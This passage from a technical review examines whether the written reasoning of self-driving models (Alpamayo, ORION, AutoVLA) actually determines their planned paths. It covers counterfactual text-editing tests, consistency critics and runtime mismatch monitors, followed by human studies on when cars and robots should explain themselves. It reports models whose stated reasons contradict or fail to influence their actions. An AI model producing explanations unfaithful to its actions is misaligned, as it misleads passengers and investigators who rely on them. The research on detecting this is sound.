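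Jeon and colleagues cut the time needed to produce six paths by 69%. The released model processes the images and writes a reasoning trace separately for each path. Most of the saving came from doing both once and using the result for all six paths. They also removed unnecessary memory copying and delays in starting calculations on the graphics processor, which shortened path generation from 2.09 to 1.19 seconds. With only one path, there is no repeated work to remove, and faster path generation saves just 0.18 of about 4 seconds. They consider 4 seconds impractical for real-time driving, although a slow model could still work alongside a faster one.

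### How saving time affects the explanation

Some efficiency gains, such as Jeon and colleagues' memory improvements and the use of flow matching, don't change the role of the text. Flow matching generates a path in 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for writing it as a series of tokens. But most of the remaining time is spent on the text, so designers are also tempted to cut or bypass it.

On the hardware in the NVIDIA paper, cutting a reasoning trace from 40 tokens to 20 would save about 35 milliseconds, but it would also leave room for fewer causes. For example, "Slowing for the crossing" might be true but omit the pedestrian, whose presence made the car prepare to stop instead of slowing slightly.

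Some designs replace the written reasons with a compressed internal code. ORION, for example, condenses its reasoning into a single planning token. Jeon and colleagues argue that any readable text such a system also produces does not reliably explain the car's path, because the planner works from the code.

Sharing one reasoning trace among several possible paths had little effect on driving. The best of six paths was on average 0.743 metres from the human driver's with a shared trace and 0.725 metres with separate traces. In simulation, the car travelled 137 metres before its first failure with a shared trace and 132 metres with separate ones. But if one path passes close to a parked van and another leaves a wide gap, a shared trace cannot explain the difference, which comes from the random starting values. It can answer the contrastive question "why this path and not that one?" only if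 the system adds the reason for its final choice.

Using separate traces may not resolve it either. Jeon and colleagues found that the traces often overlapped, because the model wrote them all from the same images and only the random choice of words differed.

**Reasons only when needed.** Alpamayo-R1 writes a trace for every plan, and Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could do so only in dangerous or ambiguous scenes. AdaThinkDrive already learns when to write one through reinforcement learning. Skipping the trace saves time on empty roads, where few people would ask for an explanation, but the model has to recognise which scenes are hard. If it treats the parked van as routine and drives on, investigators will have no trace for the decision they most want to understand. A text generated later from the logged images would be a reconstruction, like the comments that RT-VLA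 writes after a failure.

**Text and path in parallel.** A system could also start generating the text and the path at the same time, as soon as it has processed the images. Given the times in the NVIDIA paper and enough computing power to run both at full speed, the path would be ready after 29 milliseconds and the text after 90. If the path had to wait for the text, it would take 99 milliseconds, so running them in parallel would let the car brake about 70 milliseconds sooner. But the text would no longer be a cause of the path. The two might often agree because they would come from the same analysis of the scene. If the text mentioned a pedestrian, that would suggest the network had detected her, but not that the car braked because of her.

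NVIDIA's current overview describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers can train a smaller student model to imitate one of them and run the student in the car. If the student also writes reasoning traces before it plans, its text could still influence its path. If it learns only the paths, engineers who ask the cloud model why the car braked get an answer from a different model than the one that drove, which is the same problem as with the docking tree.

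## Testing whether the written reasons steer the car

Researchers can test whether a driving model's text influences its path by changing the text, keeping the images the same and seeing whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

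Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without reasoning text, images and other text inputs. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the other text inputs, which suggested that the reasoning was a by-product. However, comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one model's path depends on the content of its reasoning text.

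### Changing the text but not the scene

AutoVLA produces the text and the path as a single series of tokens, so the path can depend directly on the words before it. In ORION, the text can affect the path only through the planning token, and in Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 only through the action expert. The released Alpamayo-R1 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning.

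For each scene, the researchers edited the text that the model had written and had it plan again from the same images, past motion and random seed. They used five edits:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with dots and line breaks of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert a decision from another scene, such as accelerating instead of slowing for speed bumps.
- **Negate:** use a fixed template to deny the decision. "Stop for the pedestrian" becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed.
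- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision. A nudge to the left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge to the right around a truck on the left.

A model may react to any change in wording, even a harmless one. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

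where D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. If a reversed decision moves the path by 1 metre and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres.

To compare models, they divided this by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They tested 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, with three random seeds. Expressed as a share of the camera effect, their averages are:

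| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Rewrite | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% | 3.28 m |

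No change to the decision had as much as 20% of the camera effect, though rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision reached 23% at the final point of the path. Missing text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than wrong text did, so the presence of text seems to affect them more than its content.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text changed almost nothing, but rewriting the decision in the text moved its path by an extra 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end. Perhaps the text usually repeats information already in the images, so deleting it has little effect, while text that contradicts the images changes the path. Alpamayo-R1's path moved much less for two of the three rewritten decisions. Since the models have the same architecture, reinforcement learning may have made Alpamayo-1.5's path more sensitive to the text.

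The 20% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which manoeuvres the edits reversed. Suppose a car plans to move half a metre to the left, an edit changes this to half a metre to the right, and the car fully follows the edit. The new path ends one metre from the old one and is about half a metre away on average. That is only 15% of Alpamayo-1.5's camera effect, even though the text completely determined the direction. But if an edit cancels a stop, a car that follows it could end up tens of metres further on, far more than the camera effect. The averages combine both kinds of edit. They also ignore direction, so some of the movement they measure may not be towards the new decision.

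### Erasing the object that the text names

The text should also depend on what is in the scene. To test this with AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the text as a reason, then had each model write a new text and plan a new path.

A convincing edit has to remove an object's visible traces along with the object, because a shadow or the red glow of a tail light could still reveal it. Software found the object and followed it through the images from each camera, and people corrected its outline. The researchers compared three programs for filling in the background. Five people rated samples from 1 to 5, and the program that also removes shadows and reflections averaged 4.61, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. After a final check for leftover traces, the researchers had edited images for 157 objects named in Alpamayo-1.5's output, 164 in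 Alpamayo-R1's and 104 in AutoVLA's.

The new texts no longer mentioned the erased objects, which is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right, giving as its reason a stopped truck that blocked the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The truck therefore probably did not shape the original path, unless something else in the scene was enough to produce the same path without it.

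The researchers compared the texts and paths by hand and do not report how often the two disagreed, so the test shows only that such failures happen.

### Does the path go to the stated side?

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' original texts with their original paths. They selected scenes in which the text announced a move to the left or right, and checked on which side the path ended:

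| Model and dataset | Path ends on the stated side | Gap between median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not stated |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models' text predicts which side the car will move to about as well as a coin toss would. ORION's text included too few planned sideways moves to assess.

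However, the side on which a path ends is a poor measure of a small nudge. The side apparently depends on the direction the car points at the start, so a bend in the road can affect it more than the nudge does. A car that travels a distance d around a bend of radius R ends up roughly d²/(2R) to the side of its initial direction. At 10 metres per second, a 6.4-second path is 64 metres long, so even a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres moves its end about 4.1 metres sideways. If the road bends right and the car nudges one metre left, the path still ends about three metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction.

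*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case from a simulated drive with Alpamayo-1.5. The car was to nudge left around a trash bin, according to the text, and it did move left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Its path still ended 6.58 metres to the right because the lane curved right.

A car can also nudge around an obstacle and return to the middle of the lane before the path ends, so the endpoint doesn't show the nudge.

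Bends may not explain the whole result, though. Left and right bends should roughly cancel over 155 scenes. If Alpamayo-1.5 reliably moved one metre to the stated side and stayed there, the median endpoints should be about two metres apart, but the actual gap was one centimetre. Medians are imprecise when bends vary a lot, but some of the nudges were probably very small, finished before the endpoint, or never happened. Measuring each point's distance from the centre of the lane would help distinguish these possibilities.

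The comparison also favours AutoVLA. Its "left" and "right" paths ended about seven metres apart on DriveLM, so many of its statements were probably about turns, which are much easier to detect than nudges. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path.

### Agreement without influence

A system that generates its text and path in parallel can produce text that matches the path even though the text has no influence on it. Suppose such a system writes "slow down" and brakes in all 100 scenes with a pedestrian near a van. Researchers can't tell from this agreement that the words have no effect, but they can if they change the words to "keep speed" and the car still brakes in all 100 scenes.

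AutoVLA's results resemble a milder version of this. Its path ended on the side given in its text about nine times out of ten, but changing the decision in the text moved the path by at most 10% of the camera effect. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side less than half the time, yet the same edits moved it by 14% to 19% of the camera effect.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a similar contrast in *VLADriveBench*. They measured how well text and action agreed, and also altered the text to test its effect on the action. ORION had the highest agreement, but its text was "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanied the action without influencing it. Alpamayo-1.5 had lower agreement, but its text had a strong causal effect on the action. Agreement and causal effect can differ because the images also influence the path and can outweigh the text. The strength of the text's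 influence depended on visual salience, or how prominent things were in the images.

Changes in the text that coincide with changes in the path are also weak evidence that the text steers the car. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it did not. But a severe disturbance could change both the text and the path directly, so the study doesn't show that the text affected the path.

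A text can steer the car and still give the wrong reason. If a model writes "slow down for the pedestrian", its path may depend only on "slow down". The rewrites in the KAIST study can change the decision and the reason together, so they can't show which one affects the path. Researchers could change only the reason, from the pedestrian to the van, but the car might sensibly slow by the same amount for either. Erasing the pedestrian from the images is therefore a better test of whether she was the reason.

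### A benchmark that finds no influence

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no sign that text influences Alpamayo-1.5's path. Their main aim was to test whether driving models can tell which objects in a scene matter. They sort visible objects into three groups:

- **Active:** if the object had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or change of heading would now be different.
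- **Dormant:** the object has no such effect yet, but could have one within half a second through a single change in its own behaviour.
- **Distractor:** the object is neither active nor dormant.

In their example of a car driving through a junction, the green light is active, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk is dormant because she could step out, and a parked car is a distractor. In the van example, the pedestrian should count as active even after she disappears from view, because the car would not have slowed if she had never been there.

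A language model drafted the labels, and human reviewers corrected the labels in 46% of the scenes. They most often relabeled a supposed cause as a distractor. The benchmark has 7,285 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about recorded drives. An independent annotator checked 365 questions and disagreed with three of the answers. Dormant objects were the hardest to label consistently because people disagreed about what a pedestrian might do next.

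The benchmark tested three general-purpose models and ten driving models. The best, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four of the driving models did worse than random guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9%. The benchmark counts answers in the wrong format as errors, which may have lowered some scores.

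Alpamayo-1.5 builds on a model from the Cosmos-Reason family, so training it to drive may have removed much of this ability. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for agreement between text and path caused the loss, because it may discourage reasoning that doesn't fit typical driving. They base this on only three models with different rewards and did not retrain any of them. The questions also test what a model can answer when asked, which may differ from what it uses when it drives.

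In another test, models had to plan a path for a changed situation, such as a red light instead of a green one. Only the question described the change; the images still showed the original scene. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34%. An unchanged path can be reasonable, because a car that sees a green light should not brake just because a sentence describes a red one.

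To test directly how reasoning text influences a car's path, the researchers used a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's own text with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, speed up, turn left, and turn right. If the text steered the car, the five paths should have spread out. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion. Another driving model, OpenREAD, produced paths that began to spread out once the researchers hid the images.

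Several differences in method could explain why KAIST found an influence and Chembu and colleagues did not:

- **Number of scenes.** KAIST averaged over 349 scenes, whereas the CausalDriveBench test used one. The text could matter in some scenes and not in others. A clear green light at an open junction is the kind of scene in which the images might outweigh the text, as the Uber results suggest.
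- **Measurement.** KAIST calculated distances and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Chembu and colleagues compared plotted curves by eye, and a shift of half a metre is easy to miss on a path tens of metres long.
- **Text.** KAIST edited sentences that the model had written for the scene. The five alternatives described behaviour or events that clearly conflicted with the scene, and the model may handle such unusual text differently.
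- **Images.** KAIST used data in Alpamayo's own format. CausalDriveBench uses images half a second apart, although the four images that Alpamayo normally receives cover only 0.4 seconds in total.

Surprisingly, the text had no visible effect even with the images and past motion hidden. Alpamayo-1.5's action expert may ignore the text completely, but the result would look the same if the inserted text had not reached it. It seems more likely that the text has some influence, which varies from scene to scene, because tests at KAIST measured effects across hundreds of scenes and the Uber result supports the same conclusion.

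### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning text can improve driving without explaining it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance, from faithful reasoning.

They first examined whether better paths come with better text. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the text from two Alpamayo models, one before and one after reinforcement learning. The later model often planned more accurate paths even when its text was unchanged or worse.

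For reasoning to be fully faithful, Foutter and colleagues require each step to depend only on the one before:

p(text, path | scene) = p(description | scene) × p(reason | description) × p(decision | reason) × p(path | decision)

If someone changed the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the images showed. But the words "turn right" do not specify where the kerb is, so a car that planned from them alone could not follow the road. A practical definition would have to be less strict and let the images shape the details of the path while the text determines the manoeuvre.

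Training a model to meet even this looser definition would require many experiments on its text. Foutter and colleagues instead train the model to be consistent. They check five pairs: scene and description, description and reason, reason and decision, decision and path, and reason and path. A faithful model should pass all five checks, but they acknowledge that an unfaithful one can too, because it may calculate its path without using the text.

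Their critic, Pinocchio, is a vision-language model that estimates how likely each pair is to be consistent. They trained it on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. During reinforcement learning, the driving model gets a higher reward for an accurate path and for pairs that Pinocchio rates as consistent.

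They trained models on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Plus reward for resembling expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

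The consistency reward increased the path error by about 4% compared with rewarding accurate paths alone. Gemini both provided the labels for Pinocchio and judged the results, so the gain in consistency may partly reflect Gemini's biases. The table measures only consistency, so finding out whether the text now steers the car more would require repeating the KAIST edits on the trained model.

The researchers came closer to a causal test by adding hazards to 66 images, including fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists. Their model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes instead of three. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down, while their model braked.

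### Checking the text while the car drives

A mismatch between the text and the planned path can be a useful warning even if the text doesn't influence the path. If a car outputs text saying it will stop and then plans to accelerate, at least one is wrong. Yu and colleagues studied whether a separate program could detect such mismatches while Alpamayo-1.5 drives.

The researchers collected 150 pairs of text and path from simulations built from real drives. Annotators checked whether each text was true of the scene, safe to follow and logical. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they misdescribed something, such as saying a car was ahead when it was in the next lane. Texts about keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with only 16 of 42 for texts about changing lanes.

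Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path. Most of those 26 paths were safe, but seven were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch was linked to a much higher risk. The researchers chose the pairs for variety, so these rates may not apply to ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs.

The simplest of their programs looks up the manoeuvre in a list of 200 phrases and compares it with the path. A second version uses an AI model as a judge to compare the text with the path's coordinates. A third also gives the judge the path's position relative to the lane centre, which solves the trash bin problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding the lane data raised detected mismatches from 18 to 21 and cut false alarms from 15 to 4.

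| Check | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s | 3 cm |
| Lane data, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | not measured | – |
| Lane data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s | 52 m |
| Lane data, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s | 424 m |
| Lane data, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |

The car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev almost keeps up because it returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing out its reasoning. Some of the measured times include sending data to a remote server, so a version that runs in the car might be faster. But Jev raised a false alarm for 30% of the matching pairs, which would make it unusable for triggering emergency braking.

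Requiring alarms on two consecutive plans can reduce false alarms. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%. This stricter setting might suit an automatic intervention, while a more sensitive one could flag drives for engineers to review later.

All these results exclude the 50 unreliable texts, which people had to identify by hand. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set came with such texts. If the car fails to detect the pedestrian near the van, generates text describing the road as clear and keeps its speed, its text matches its path, so even a perfect consistency check would not flag the error.

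## When to explain to a passenger or bystander

A correct explanation can still come too late or distract people at the wrong moment. Researchers have studied this mainly in driving simulators, using short messages written in advance. These experiments show how people respond to a good explanation, but they don't test whether a car could produce one in time.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

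*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared messages about what a car is doing with messages about why. In a simulator, 64 university students drove a 12 km course for about half an hour. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically if a collision was imminent, for example when a jaywalker appeared. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

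The researchers tracked six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only the number of times the car went over the edge of the road differed significantly. Students who heard only the action drove worst, possibly because the message made them feel that the car was in charge. Those who heard both parts drove best but felt worst. These are the main differences, with the last column calculated from the reported means and standard deviations:

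| Measure | Groups compared | Averages | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times over the road edge | Action only / action and reason | 2.81 / 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Anxiety, annoyance and frustration | Action and reason / reason only | 15.57 / 11.75 | 0.6 |
| Acceptance of the car | With a reason / without | 24.32 / 21.35 | 0.6 |

The first difference is large, but it may partly be luck. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, and a standard correction for testing six measures would require 0.008 or lower. According to the paper, higher mood scores mean better moods, yet the group described as feeling worst has the higher average. This makes sense only if the scores are totals of the negative feelings.

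The driving result applies to people who are still steering. A badly worded message can't make a passenger steer off the road, but it could still make them anxious.

### Seven seconds before or one second after

For passengers, the timing of a message may matter more. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, had 32 people ride in a simulated car that drove itself. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, and on each ride the car did three unexpected things, such as changing its route. The rides differed in the explanation:

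- no explanation
- an explanation seven seconds before the action
- an explanation within one second after the action
- an explanation beforehand, followed seven seconds later by a request for permission to act

Du and colleagues found that people trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. The type of ride accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust, leaving aside differences between people (a figure calculated from the reported test statistic). Average trust across the "before" and "after" rides was not significantly higher than trust with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four rides. People thought the car was less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it simply explained in advance.

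However, each type of ride had its own set of events. The advance explanations covered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the later ones included a truck that stopped abruptly. A truck's sudden stop might reduce trust whenever the explanation is given. To separate the effect of timing from that of the events, researchers would have to rotate the events between the conditions.

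*Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported the same pattern, with an average trust score of 5.9 for advance explanations and 5.6 for the other three conditions. Those results were preliminary, came from only eight people, and were not statistically significant. The two papers probably shouldn't count as independent evidence, because the team, the simulator and the four conditions were essentially the same.

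### A sentence lasts longer than an emergency stop

Seven seconds' notice is possible only if the car can see what is coming. At 50 km/h, it travels 97 metres in that time. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van gives much less warning, and speech is slow. At 2.5 words per second, the messages from the first experiment and a full explanation would take this long:

| Message | Words | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
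|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.8 s | 11 m |
| "Car is braking" | 3 | 1.2 s | 17 m |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 7 | 2.8 s | 39 m |
| "Braking hard because a pedestrian has stepped out from behind the van" | 12 | 4.8 s | 67 m |

A car that brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, stops from 50 km/h in 1.7 seconds and 12 metres. If the longest message starts when the car begins to brake, the car stops before the passenger has heard the whole word "pedestrian", and the message continues for another three seconds.

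**Before a stop**, the car can usually explain only why it is being cautious. As it approaches a parked van that hides a crossing, a voice could say "Slowing, hidden crossing", which takes just over a second. This would prepare the passenger for a stop, but people will soon ignore the warning if they hear it at every parked van.

During the stop, there is time for a word or two. A short tone is faster and attracts the passenger's attention, but it can't convey the reason for the stop. A display can outline the pedestrian until the passenger looks up. A light on one side of the cabin could show where the danger is, but not what it is.

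**After the stop**, a full sentence is useful, and the passenger may also want to know what happens next. "We stopped for a pedestrian and will continue once she has crossed" takes about five seconds to say, and there is time for that while the car is stationary. The experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that such a message may not increase trust. They cite a study by Körber and colleagues in which explanations given after a request to take over did not significantly increase trust, but did help people feel that they understood the system.

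A pedestrian can't hear a voice inside the car and mainly needs to know whether the car will wait for her. A light or display on the outside can signal this, and another at the back can warn the driver behind. *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Atakishiyev, 2024) illustrates both with one of Waymo's self-driving cars.

### Asking a driver to take over

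Some cars drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested requests that came 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation stopped driving. A 12-word explanation takes 4.8 seconds, so it would be too long for a 4-second warning and would leave only 3.2 seconds of an 8-second one. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to take over, although the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A driver who waited for the explanation to end would therefore often take over too late.

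Drivers can respond before a message ends, so "take over" should come first and the reason second. The experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) includes both a message in this order and a plain "Please take over".

Part of the message doesn't need words. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, a countdown showed how much time was left. Speech also doesn't help a driver who can't hear it, so *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) considers requests that use more than one sense. Vibration in the seat or steering wheel is one possibility.

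### Interrupting a passenger

Most events on a ride are not emergencies, so a car also has to avoid talking too much. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested this with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. At different times, they watched the road, watched a video on their phone, or did a counting task on the phone that paused for advertisements.

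Everyone experienced two versions of the car's voice. One announced every event immediately. The other was selective, and could speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or stay silent. The researchers had decided in advance what the selective version would do in each case. After each event, people rated the car's communication from 1 to 7. Each cell shows the average when the voice always spoke, followed by the average for the selective version:

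| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Interruption | Usefulness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 | 4.66 → 4.46 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 | 4.37 → 4.61 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 | 6.05 → 6.07 |
| Later arrival time | Counting task | After 20 s | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 | 4.17 → 5.20 |
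| Blocked drop-off point | Video | After 20 s | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 | 4.05 → 5.00 |
| Mild slowdown | Video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 | 3.68 → 5.20 |

Waiting worked best because the two delayed messages seemed less intrusive and more appropriate, and their usefulness did not change significantly. Silence also reduced interruption, but people found it much less useful, especially when a pedestrian crossed. Although they could see the pedestrian themselves, some wanted to know that the car had detected her too. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event".

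Average trust was practically identical, at 4.95 when the voice always spoke and 4.96 when it was selective. But people who already trusted self-driving cars tended to prefer the selective version, with a correlation of 0.79 between initial trust and how much more appropriate they found it. A nervous first-time passenger and a regular commuter may therefore need different settings.

Both versions played the same message at the same moment for the emergency vehicle, yet people rated the message 0.56 points more intrusive in the selective version, perhaps because the rest of the ride was quieter. Contrast with other events could therefore cause differences of about half a point. Silence lowered interruption ratings by around two points, which is too much for this contrast to explain.

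### Robots that talk while they move

The simulated cars played recorded messages, but some robots compose explanations while operating. In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) built a system for a small indoor robot that encounters people in hallways. One model writes a caption for the camera image, and another produces a Grad-CAM heat map. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then turns both into a sentence, which the robot speaks aloud while showing the heat map on its screen.

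The robot seemed to move better with explanations. Its autonomous trips took 22.6 seconds on average instead of 25.3, with 18 sudden stops instead of 21. But these are averages over four runs, and the researchers do not report how much the runs varied. If someone blocked the robot for ten seconds in one run, the average would rise by 2.5 seconds, almost the entire difference. The published procedure also appears to reroute the robot around people only when the explanation system is on. If so, better routes could account for the improvement.

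The explanations probably came too late to help anyway. They took about 20 seconds on average to appear, and up to 51, so a typical one would arrive as the trip was ending. Sotomi and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the robot's small computer and expect better hardware to cut it to under five seconds.

Faster hardware would not make the explanations faithful. The language model's instructions are to begin with "I see" and end with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice", so the sentence could announce a left turn while the planner turns right. The heat map comes from an image model that doesn't steer the robot, so unlike PilotNet's masks, it isn't evidence of what influenced the movement.

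*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) connects the words more closely to the movement. Its four-legged robot guides blind people by a handle. A language model receives a list of detected obstacles and the next points on the planned path, and writes a message of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". "Moving right" describes the robot's actual plan, but the implication that the chair is the reason is still the language model's guess, because the path might turn right there even without the chair.

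Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. They tried three versions and rated each on a five-point scale:

| Information | Interval between messages | Satisfaction with explanations | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 s | 3.30 | not stated |
| Obstacles and path | 3 s | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Obstacles and path, with a longer memory of obstacles | 2 s | 3.26 | 3.49 |

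People were significantly more satisfied with the second version than with the third. The difference in trust was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither was the difference in satisfaction between the first two versions.

The third version may have produced too much speech. One of its messages was "Person left 4.7m. Continue forward, path clear ahead." If the speech software reads out the distance in full, this message has 11 words and takes 4.4 seconds at 2.5 words per second, but a new message was due every two seconds. The sighted participants found the messages too frequent, while the two visually impaired participants did not report feeling overloaded. Two people are hardly evidence about blind users in general, but blind users also depend on the messages for information that others can normally see.

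### Liking, understanding and trusting

People can like an explanation without understanding the robot any better, and they can trust a robot more than they should. The studies of the two robots relied on questionnaires, which are much better at measuring whether people like an explanation than whether they understand the robot or trust it too much.

In the hallway study by Sotomi and colleagues, 73% of the 30 people surveyed agreed that the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions. But the wording of the explanations did not depend on the planner's decisions, so people may have felt that they understood without learning anything about how the robot chose its path. A better test is to pause the robot and ask people what it will do next, as researchers have done with software agents. If explanations improve understanding, people who hear them should predict the robot's movements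 more accurately than people who don't.

Satisfaction and trust can also be hard to tell apart. In the guide-robot study, the two scores had a correlation of 0.95, and Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But each person filled in both questionnaires right after the same walk, so enjoying the walk might have raised both scores. The surveys on CEMA's explanations had a similar problem.

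Trust is useful only if it matches the system's reliability. Suppose one car detects 99 of 100 hidden pedestrians in tests and another detects 80. If the same friendly voice raises trust by one point in both cars, passengers may like it equally, but in the second car it makes them less likely to notice danger. An explanation should raise trust in the first car and lower it in the second. To test whether it does, researchers would have to vary how well the car drives and see whether people step in more often when it drives badly. In the simulator studies described here, the cars responded sensibly to every planned event, so higher trust was never a mistake.

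The guide robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or support beams that its software failed to detect. Yet both visually impaired participants said its definite tone made them trust it more. "It wasn't guessing," one of them said. Language models can sound definite even when their information is wrong, so tone is a poor guide to reliability.

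People do respond to errors they can recognise. In a driving study with 232 people, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) gave some participants wrong explanations, such as one about a cyclist when the obstacle was a pedestrian. Those participants rated the car's driving lower, even though it was identical. If the explanation and the driving depend on the same detection software, the lower ratings are sensible, because confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian could affect both. But if a separate model writes the explanation, as on the hallway robot, its mistakes are weak evidence about the driving, and people may lose trust in a car that drives well.

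### When to speak and when to stay silent

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model decides when to explain by comparing the car's action with the passenger's latest request. It calls for an explanation only if the action conflicts with the request or delays it for a clear safety reason. For example, a passenger who has asked to go faster gets an explanation if the car slows down. This avoids many unnecessary explanations, but sudden braking could still alarm a passenger who has made no request and so gets no explanation.

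The experiments suggest broader rules, which depend on what the person has to do and can see:

1. If someone has to act at once, start with a sound and the required action, and give the reason afterwards.
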